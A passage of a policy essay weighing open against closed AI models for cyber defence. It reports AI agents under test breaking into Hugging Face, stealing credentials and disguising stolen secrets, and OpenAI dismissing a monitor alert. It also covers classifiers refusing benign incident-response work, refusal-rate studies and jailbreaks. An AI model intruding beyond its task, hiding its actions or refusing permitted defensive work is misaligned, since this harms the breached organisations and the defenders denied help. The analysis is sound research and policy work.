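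Attackers also differ too much for one average to describe them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates well-resourced attackers, who can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, from opportunists, who mostly use what is freely available. Withholding a model delays only attackers who have no other way to get it or something equally good. If a group finds other ways at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). At that date, publication accounts for the same share of the model's usefulness to the group.

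Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders. Without publication, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack an equal tool after one year. If the tool is equally useful to both, publishing it helps defenders more than the attackers whom governments fear most. This is the alliance's best theoretical support. But for opportunists with no other way to get such a tool, the figure is 100%, so the outcome depends on how many opportunists there are and how much damage they can do with a better tool. Commey does not claim to know this. In his simulations, controlled access, a defender-first release and two kinds of immediate open release each come out best under some assumptions.

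### A release that nobody can undo

The net-benefit formula treats publication as a choice with one payoff and ignores that it cannot be undone. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish the weights later if the fears prove groundless. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back, even if, as Kapoor and colleagues note, hosting sites agree to stop distributing them.

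This makes waiting valuable when the developer is unsure of the numbers. In the table's first row, suppose the number of attackers without an equal tool is equally likely to be 100 or 200. Publishing now brings a net benefit of $40m if there are 100 and a net loss of $20m if there are 200, for an average gain of $10m. If a few months of controlled access would reveal the true number, the developer could publish only in the good case and expect $20m, minus whatever the blocked defenders lose in the meantime. Publishing later may therefore be worth more than publishing now. If the developer would learn nothing useful in those months, waiting only adds to defenders' losses.

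*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management (2026)* concludes that tests before release have to carry much more weight for open models than for closed ones. It also raises the possibility that such tests are better at revealing danger than at showing that a model is safe. The paper holds that open weights favour attackers, partly because an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender must guard against them all. This argument is too simple, since well-run networks have several layers of defence and one exploit seldom defeats them all, but the point about recall does not depend on it.

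The irreversibility of releasing a model's weights should count for more the further the model is ahead of those already public. Nobody can recall GLM-5.2, but recalling it would achieve little if comparable models are available anyway. If a model were well beyond anything public, its owner would have to guess at harms that nobody had yet been able to observe. Closed access can also cause lasting losses, for instance through a breach at the provider, and Commey's model allows for them.

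### What the argument needs measured

Most of these theories are about finding and repairing flaws, whereas Sundaram's example is about reading the records of an intrusion. Defenders are better placed for that task because they hold their own logs, which attackers generally do not, and can act on an answer the same day without waiting for customers to install anything. An open model that was good at reading logs and poor at breaking into networks would clearly favour defenders. Commey makes the related point that a model can be an adequate substitute for one of these tasks and not for another, so a single score for "cyber capability" would hide the differences between tasks, which matter most here.

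To get from theory to a verdict, someone would have to find out:

- how many defenders closed models actually refuse, how many of them could get verified access before an emergency, and how many could afford to run an open model instead
- how much better or faster those defenders work with an open model than with the tools they have now
- which attackers lack an equally good tool, counted separately for skilled groups and opportunists, which requires evidence from real attacks
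- how much additional damage each kind of attacker does once he has the tool
- the capability lag, measured separately for analysing an intrusion, finding flaws and carrying out an attack
- the time from finding a flaw to installing the repair, including at the slowest organisations, since an average would conceal them
- how many opportunists an open model's built-in guardrails deter, and how much legitimate work the same guardrails obstruct

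## The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

The alliance's members base their case on one real emergency, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it had shut the agents out. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report in August. The two companies broadly agree about the attack, but almost everything known about the response comes from Hugging Face's own account.

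### From first action to disclosure

According to Hugging Face's summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The first action dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent the first part of that time elsewhere on the internet. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point: the campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half of them. The daily totals below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

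| July 2026 | Event | Recovered actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 (Thu–Fri) | The agents work outside Hugging Face's production systems | 4,914 |
| 11 (Sat) | They enter those systems | 7,677 |
| 12 (Sun) | They spread further | 3,892 |
| 13 (Mon) | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 1,130 |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data | |
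| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own tests | |
| 20 | The two companies connect their investigations | |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | |
| 27 | Hugging Face publishes its detailed account | |

According to OpenAI's report, the agents obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to the test they were trying to pass.

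Most of the 17,600 actions failed. In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company wrote that a capable human could have found the same weaknesses. The number of attempts made the defenders' work harder because thousands of failures hid the few successes, and reconstructing the attack by hand was impractical.

### A missed alarm

Hugging Face was already using a language model to separate signs of an attack from everyday noise, and in its first disclosure the company credited this triage with revealing the intrusion. The disclosure does not name the model, so the detection is not evidence for either open or closed models. Forlini reported on 20 July that the company had used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but Hugging Face credits that model only with the later analysis.

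The detailed account shows that detection worked less well. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), several security systems detected unusual activity and an AI agent connected the signs, but the system rated the result too low to alert the staff on duty. noze interprets the same account slightly differently, saying the signs were never connected while the attack was running. In both readings, the alarm failed over a weekend while the agents were moving through the company's clusters. A CyberScoop commentary concludes that detection limited the damage but came too late to prevent the loss.

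Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* argues that the main weakness was in getting from evidence to a decision to act. Recorded Future sells a product for that step, but Hugging Face's repairs support the diagnosis. Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Sundaram's argument starts from the need for speed. But the delay known to have helped the agents while they were still inside came from an alarm that did not go off, and no closed platform contributed to it. Once the security staff took up the case, they found the component through which the agents had entered, switched it off and cut the agents' access to the internal network, without needing permission from any AI company.

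### The refusals

The staff then had to find out what the agents had done. They started with commercial closed models, but the first disclosure says this "did not work" because the providers' guardrails blocked requests containing real attack commands and hostile code. The detailed account names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and says they refused much of the work, though not all of it. In noze's summary of the complaint, the guardrails treated analysing how an exploit works the same as launching one.

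This is good evidence for the members' claim about refusals. A team responding to a real intrusion asked for help with legitimate work and did not get most of it. Anthropic has partly corroborated the claim. The Stack reports that when the company re-released Fable on 30 June, it said it had deliberately set its safety classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably benign. Hugging Face ran into these about two weeks later, so the refusals were a foreseeable result of how Anthropic had set the classifiers.

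It is harder to say how often other responders would run into the same problem. The first disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural, but the only models Hugging Face is reported to have named belong to one company, which had just tightened its rules under government pressure. The disclosure doesn't include the number of blocked requests or an estimate of the time lost to them.

### What GLM-5.2 did

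Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It used a quantised copy, meaning one that stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. In its first disclosure the company lists four results:

- a reconstructed timeline of the attack
- a set of "indicators of compromise", the traces by which a defender can recognise the same intruder elsewhere
- a map of the credentials that the agents had touched
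- a separation of real damage from decoy activity

According to the detailed account, the agents had disguised much of what they stole, so an ordinary search of the logs missed most of the exposed secrets. With GLM-5.2's help, the staff worked out the disguise, recovered the key to it from the logs and found roughly four times as many secrets as the first search had. A team that trusted the first search would have left the missed secrets in use. The staff also used the model to build a tool for browsing the agents' actions.

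OpenAI's report provides a small independent check on Hugging Face's investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response, so its investigation had identified real thefts before it heard from OpenAI.

Hugging Face's claim that AI did in hours "what would usually take days" is weaker evidence. It is the company's own estimate, and it compares AI with the usual way of working, not with a smaller open model or a closed model that agreed to help. The hours can only cover a first pass, because on 16 July the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, and the detailed account came eleven days later.

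The reconstruction also did not establish how many agents took part. Hugging Face described an autonomous agent system, but an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, later found that about 700 agents were involved, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026). No model could have discovered this from Hugging Face's data alone, because much of the evidence was on OpenAI's machines.

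Still, GLM-5.2 was useful for investigating an attack by stronger models. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model that it describes as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. Forlini cites press comparisons that put GLM-5.2 level with the older GPT-5.5. This fits Hugging Face's modest advice to keep a capable local model ready better than it fits the Linux Foundation's claim that defenders need models of "equivalent capability" to attackers'. A responder reading logs after an attack apparently does not need a model as capable as the one that produced them.

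### Did GLM-5.2 contain the intrusion?

Nvidia and Akamai credit GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, and some of the press gave it more credit than that. In the headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, the model itself contains the hack (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai). Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, wrote of an "unexpected victory" for Chinese AI over a rogue OpenAI agent.

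The order of events does not support this. According to ZenML's summary, the staff shut down the vulnerable component and cut the agents' network access before starting the forensic work that Opus and Fable failed to help with. EconoTimes, which compared Hugging Face's account with a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, also says the security team had contained the intrusion before GLM-5.2 played a role.

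To reconstruct the 17,600 actions, Hugging Face used records from an outside machine that the agents had made their base. In the passage that Schneier reprints, the company says it retrieved those records "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", so GLM-5.2 cannot have analysed them before the counter-intervention began. The staff may have tried the model on other logs earlier, but that would be a much smaller role than the one described in the headlines.

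The companies' own wording makes the confusion understandable. Hugging Face wrote in its first disclosure that its AI analysis let it "match the adversary's speed", which sounds as if the attack was still under way. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that by the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had stopped the activity and started on "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models". This could mean that Hugging Face used the open models for both containment and reconstruction, or only for reconstruction.

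Nvidia and Akamai have a point if containment is defined more loosely, to include keeping attackers out afterward. An intruder who has stolen passwords can use them to get back in after his connection is cut, and anyone else who finds them can get in too. By finding four times as many exposed secrets, the staff and GLM-5.2 closed ways in that might otherwise have stayed open.

But Hugging Face did not rely on the list alone. It replaced credentials even for clusters that the agents had not directly accessed, and it rebuilt its compromised core clusters from scratch. A company without an AI model could do the same, though with more disruption and less assurance that it had missed nothing. GLM-5.2 made the clean-up better informed, but the incident does not show that the agents would have stayed inside longer without the model.

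### Confidentiality

Keeping the evidence in-house was a benefit of using GLM-5.2. The logs contained secrets that the staff had not yet found, so the staff could not have removed every secret before sending the logs to an outside service. An extra copy of the logs would have been another place from which the secrets could leak.

However, Hugging Face had tried the closed models first. Some of the attack material must have left the company before it switched to GLM-5.2, because a provider's classifier can only block requests that reach the provider, and Opus and Fable did not refuse everything. The company's statement that none of this material left its systems can only apply to its work with GLM-5.2. Trying the closed models first also suggests that confidentiality was not the deciding factor for Hugging Face. A hospital or a bank, which has stricter duties over its records, might not have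 sent any requests to the closed models.

### Could Hugging Face have arranged permission beforehand?

Both closed-model companies ran verified-access programmes. Anthropic had introduced its Cyber Verification Program by April 2026, along with Claude Opus 4.7, according to *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026). Anthropic's support pages now list incident response and malware analysis among the programme's permitted uses, but these terms apply to models released after July, so they do not show what an approved user could have done with Fable during the intrusion.

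The published accounts do not say whether Hugging Face had applied to Anthropic's programme, which affects how to interpret the refusals. If the company had never applied, it might have avoided them by doing so in the spring, and the case mainly shows that responders should arrange access before an incident. If Anthropic had approved the company and the models still refused, the case would be much stronger evidence for the alliance, because verified access would have failed in the kind of incident it was meant for.

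The sequence is clearer with OpenAI, which announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme, after the intrusion and the analysis. That was a helpful gesture, but it also shows the weakness of any scheme that depends on applying in time. Hugging Face knows the AI industry as well as almost any company, yet it had apparently not signed up before it needed to. Smaller organisations seem less likely to have done so.

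The same objection applies to running an open model, which also takes preparation. Hugging Face had suitable machines and staff who could deploy a very large model during an emergency. One reader commenting on the company's disclosure asked whether a firm without a costly server was "flapping in the breeze". Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers. That is plausible for a heavily quantised copy, though it would run more slowly than on a data-centre server.

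Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on the refusals. In its published response to the incident, Anthropic said it had searched its past cybersecurity tests for cases like OpenAI's and found unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it was sharing its experience of the guardrails with the providers concerned.

Others concluded that closed models should refuse less. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. Looser guardrails would have solved Hugging Face's immediate problem without publishing any weights, but they would also have applied to attackers. The refusals are therefore evidence that something should change, but at least three remedies would address them: looser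 guardrails for everyone, verified access that works in an emergency, and local open models.

### An attack by closed models

OpenAI had not published the weights of the models that broke into Hugging Face, and it never intended to release the one that did most of the damage. Keeping the weights private did not stop the models from breaking into another company's network. OpenAI's control over the models did not help during the attack either. In late June, a monitoring tool had alerted the company to odd behaviour in a run of the same type of test, but its on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended it. The company concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

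After OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down nearly all work involving that family of models by 23 July. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model, and it locked the weights away. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could not have shut down other people's copies. The incident is a real example of the critics' point that open-weight models cannot be recalled.

OpenAI also maintains that the safeguards on its commercial service would have identified the agents' activity as unsafe. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and the intrusion cannot confirm the claim because the test ran without those safeguards. If OpenAI is right, the incident supports keeping guardrails on powerful models, since the ones it had removed might have prevented the attack. But the incident also shows a drawback of guardrails, because those Anthropic had tightened got in the way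 of the investigation.

The agents also differed from criminals in how they handled destructive commands. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face staff who wrote the detailed account, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent such a command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. An extortion gang would have run the commands for real, and after two and a half days inside it might have left little to save. The case may therefore understate how much speed matters. It also suggests that defenders first need a working alarm and a quick way to cut off access, and then log analysis.

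### A witness with an interest

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Delangue had argued against restricting them before the intrusion. Four days after the disclosure, a member of the company's staff published *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to self-hosting an open model for defence, which told every corporate security team to act on the lesson of the intrusion "right now". The next day, OpenAI's statement quoted Delangue as saying that the incident proved the need for AI safety work in the open.

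There are still reasons to believe the company's account. It admitted trying closed models first, which is awkward for the leading host of open models. It also disclosed that its own alarm had failed, and it expressly declined to use its experience as an argument against safety measures on closed models. Its interest is more likely to have influenced its emphasis, for example on the refusals over the missed alarm, than the facts it reported.

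noze observed that outside forensic confirmation was still missing when the detailed account appeared. Since then, CrowdStrike has helped OpenAI to check its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research have studied the agents' behaviour. That work is mainly about the attack. The refusals and the performance of GLM-5.2 still rest on what Hugging Face has reported, and it would take the blocked requests themselves to test how reasonable each refusal was.

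### Other responders

Willison (2026), an independent developer, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software defence. It is much better documented than the other cases. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* opens with a letter whose writer says his team recently had its "own version" of Hugging Face's experience. This suggests that Hugging Face was not the only one affected, but a line in a newsletter is not enough to establish how serious the team's episode was or whether an open model solved it.

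SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a developer's claim that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had refused the work. Sacks repeated the claim to support his own argument. However, it is about fixing software before an attack rather than responding to one, and it comes from a single user who did not run a controlled comparison. Helton's own complaint is milder. In April, Anthropic's guardrails stopped him when he asked Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options. This was an inconvenience, and he was not dealing with an intruder in his network at the time.

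But OpenAI, while cleaning up its research systems after the same intrusion, used its own closed models to search critical infrastructure for further vulnerabilities. Closed models can evidently do demanding security work during a response when the responder controls what they may do. OpenAI had that control because it owned the models, and Hugging Face got it by downloading an open model.

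## Permission in practice: how closed models screen security work

Software, rather than a person at the AI company, usually decides whether a defender gets what Sundaram calls "permission to act." It screens each request as it arrives, and a defender who wants more lenient screening has to apply beforehand for a less restricted account. A government can also cut everyone off at once, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Advance approval helps with the screening but does little about a government cutoff.

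### How Fable 5's classifiers sort requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its safeguards as the strongest the company had applied.

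Safety classifiers were a particularly important part of them. Anthropic trains them to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
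| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to see how it works, repairing known flaws | Allow |

Under the written rules, a defender investigating an intrusion needs no permission. Anthropic adds that any blocks on benign work are likely to be false positives. By that standard, the refusals Hugging Face received in July were mostly errors.

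Such errors are easy to make because the categories describe tasks, while a classifier's only input is text. Suppose a responder pastes in a log and asks what the intruder did. Her task is benign, but the log contains the command the intruder used to switch off the antivirus software, and that command belongs in the prohibited category. The classifier has to distinguish her request to explain the command from a request to improve it. In two later models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers check all of the model's input, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. This can affect incident responders in particular, because they spend much of their time giving a model hostile text that somebody else wrote.

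Some of the category boundaries also separate tasks that a responder may need to do together. Taking malware apart is classed as benign but debugging it is prohibited, even though a responder may have to repair a damaged malicious program before she can find out what it does.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

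One reason is the trade-off between missed attacks and false positives. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 security requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier misses 10 of those and wrongly blocks 1,000 legitimate requests. With a wide margin, it misses one and wrongly blocks 5,000. The wide margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 4,000 more legitimate ones. That is worthwhile if any of the nine would have led to a break-in at a hospital, but not if they would only have caused a nuisance.

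The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a request past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for only one narrow kind of request. If the margin is wide, a person using one may get only answers that fall within the margin, which are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was of this minor kind.

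The third reason is commercial. Anthropic expected false positives to frustrate users and accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Security workers therefore bore much of the burden of making the model available to everyone else. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* predicts that the company will reduce errors but keep its cautious approach.

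### What a blocked user receives

In Anthropic's own apps, when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request. With the later Opus 5 models, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back can trigger the block again because the text that caused it is still in the conversation.

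According to Anthropic's guide for developers, companies that connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they have set up the switch to Opus 4.8 themselves. With the Opus 5 models, the refusal arrives under the code for a successful request, with a note about why the model stopped, so a program that checks only for error codes could mistake it for a finished job. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so even professional testers had to search the logs to learn which model had replied.

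A person using the model directly can accept the weaker answer or reword the question, but an automated tool working through thousands of log entries may do neither, and its operator may not notice the gaps.

### How often defenders meet refusals

Complaints began within days of the release. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team told TechCrunch that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related" (quoted in Snyk's *When a Government Pulls an AI Model*, 2026). *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, published by the business file-storage company Box, relays a complaint closer to Sundaram's. A researcher at SANS, a security training institute, found that requests for incident response, detection work and basic forensics went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this switch happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Box points out that security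 teams' sessions are not representative. Anthropic seems to agree, since it tells people who use Fable for routine security tasks that they "should expect high fallback rates".

Tests of Fable 5 have found rates of switching or refusal from zero to nearly 100%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects several of these tests. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, saw the switch on about 8% of tasks in a broad set of tests, most of them science questions, and on about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Endor Labs, a software security company, gave the model 200 tasks that involved fixing security flaws and found no safety refusals. The last two results are compatible, because repairing a known flaw is on Anthropic's benign list and many exam questions about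 attack techniques presumably are not. None of these tests covered responding to an intrusion.

The best measurement of how often models refuse defenders' own requests comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), but the models it covers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3, all date from 2024. The paper analysed 2,390 prompts from a national competition in which teams of American students defend live systems against professional attackers. A program flagged 12.2% of the answers because they contained phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I'm unable to". The rate was 19.5% for Claude, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama.

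The rates varied widely by task:

| Task | Share of answers flagged as refusals |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (tightening its settings against attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis is less reassuring than it looks, because Campbell and colleagues put each prompt in the first category it matched and checked log analysis last. A question about malware in a log therefore counted as malware analysis.

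The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms common in attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", and 11.2% of other prompts. But they tended to refuse requests that resembled an attack in substance, whatever the exact wording. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from the prompts, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on attack terms and claims of authority together scored 0.57, while those based on a numerical summary of each prompt's whole meaning scored 0.83.

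The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said that their work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. When the researchers removed the statements and resubmitted the prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model can answer on a second attempt what it refused on the first, and the paper reports no second attempt with the original wording. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat claims of authority as a warning sign because attackers make them too.

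The researchers also measured errors in their counting method but did not correct for them. Three of them read 200 answers by hand, half of which the program had flagged as refusals. They counted only 35% of the 200 as refusals and agreed with the program on 80%. The program had therefore wrongly flagged 35 answers in the first 100 and missed five refusals in the other 100. If the same error rates held across the whole set, the errors would nearly cancel and leave the overall refusal rate at about 12%. But the rate for malware analysis would fall to roughly 26%, and the rate for incident response to roughly 16%.

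Not every refusal was a mistake. In the paper's example, a student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and Llama declined to write it. Training defenders is a legitimate purpose, but an attacker would want the same tool. The study is good evidence that models refuse some honest defensive work and that telling them the work is honest does not help. Its percentages are a poor guide to Fable 5, because Fable 5 has separate classifiers that none of the three models had in this form.

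OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports newer figures from an internal test made up of requests for things like chains of exploits and ways around a login, which someone reading logs rarely needs. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of the requests with its classifiers on and 2.0% with them off, as approved defenders on OpenAI's lower tier had it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security specialists, answered 95.0%. The small difference between the first two results shows that for such requests the refusals come almost entirely from GPT-5.6 Sol's own training, so switching off the classifiers changes little.

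Researchers disagree about what developers should do instead. Campbell and colleagues want models to consider a user's authority and intent. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting stated intent aside and judging the requested content by how much it adds to an attack, how risky and technically complex it is, how much it helps defence and how often legitimate users ask for it. This would probably help the responder with a log, since explaining a command that has already run adds little to any attack. It would help a penetration tester much less, because a working exploit is equally dangerous whoever asks for it. Someone has to check who she is, and nobody can do that reliably from the text of a conversation.

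### Verified access

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now check users outside the conversation. Their schemes are the main rival to the alliance's answer.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since a revision on 6 October 2026:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, security operations, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
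| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

Even an individual with an ordinary paid plan can apply for the lowest tier, which includes incident response. All three tiers include recent Mythos models. In April, only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

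Two days is a long time to wait for approval when a company has just found an intruder, though it is quick for one preparing for trouble. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. Approval also does not always bring immediate access. In a large organisation, an administrator must assign the access to particular staff or projects, and customers who use Mythos through an outside cloud provider wait about five more working days.

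Anthropic requires users enrolled in the scheme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, though organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models don't have to do this for internal work. It also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Defense Access requires users to give a second proof of identity at login and to replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will also require a login method that resists phishing and will stop accepting long-lived keys. These precautions are sensible, since a stolen key to a less restricted model would be valuable to a criminal, but they also mean that a responder depends on more things working while her company's own login systems may be compromised or shut down.

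Anthropic warns approved users to expect some refusals and classifier blocks even on work that their tier allows. It can also narrow or withdraw their access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an automated monitor misclassified a responder's analysis of an attack as an attempt to launch one, the responder's account could presumably appear to break those policies, though no example has come to light.

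By default, Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that handles incidents for clients needs separate approval for each service, and approval takes about a week. Small companies are more likely to hire such a firm than to employ incident responders, so the rule affects many defenders who never deal with Anthropic.

The programme was much narrower during the Hugging Face intrusion. Before October it had a single level, which covered Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Sonnet 5. The security company MindFort dates Opus 5 to 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The programme did not cover Fable 5, and Anthropic was still blocking high-risk work on that model for everyone, saying it could not yet limit access well enough. If Hugging Face had enrolled in the spring, it could probably have used Opus 4.7 or 4.8 with looser guardrails, but apparently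 not Fable 5. Enrolment would therefore have helped with only some of the refusals.

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. In an example from the scheme's earlier form, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 for an exploit for a known flaw. Without trusted access, the model declined and offered a tool to check for vulnerable software and rules for spotting attacks in logs. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a server to test it on. A penetration tester needs the exploit, though an incident responder might have been content with the detection tool and rules.

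Since August, OpenAI's Daybreak has had two tiers. Blue covers incident response, malware analysis and similar defensive work, and is open to individuals. Red adds exploit development and penetration testing, and individuals cannot normally apply for it. Blue users now get fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its newer models, including GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red users. A responder in the lower tier must choose between OpenAI's best models with the usual safeguards and an older one with fewer. Anthropic's lower tier includes Mythos, so its users do not face this choice.

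OpenAI sets no target time for approval decisions, and buying its services does not guarantee approval. It does not offer approved users zero data retention by default, and individuals must sign in with a physical security key. Users also have to turn on the reduced guardrails. In Codex, the company's programming tool, the setting is off by default, so an approved responder who forgets to turn it on will still get the usual refusals.

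A company can benefit without enrolling if its security supplier has enrolled. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets firms including IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its models into products and managed services. All four belong to the alliance, so some of the companies that argue for open models also distribute closed ones. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and for some defensive products, but not yet for products in which a supplier's customers could prompt the model themselves.

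Project Glasswing no longer has exclusive access to Mythos, now that the verification programme offers the same family of models. Glasswing's partners have also been working with Anthropic on common rules for jailbreaks since the events of June.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On the evening of 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a US export-control order. According to the company's statement, as quoted by Snyk, the order required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

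The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to CyberScoop, another researcher had also claimed a jailbreak, and the administration reasoned that foreign adversaries could do whatever researchers in the United States could. Axios adds in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* that officials were reportedly also worried about Chinese access to Mythos.

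The government did not publish the order or its evidence, so most of what is known about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play it down. The company later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen a copy of Amazon's findings, supported part of this account. She wrote on her blog that the prompts were of a kind meant for defensive work. If both are right, the bypass added very little risk, and the order deprived defenders of a tool while doing little to hinder attackers.

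Alex Stamos, former head of security at Facebook, made this argument in an open letter to the Secretary of Commerce and the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatures on 14 June, and the total later reached nearly 150. The signatories included the computer scientist Paul Vixie and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security firm Sophos. They asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that the controls hurt defenders more than attackers and that other leading models had the same weakness. Edgard Capdevielle, the head of Nozomi Networks, similarly told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

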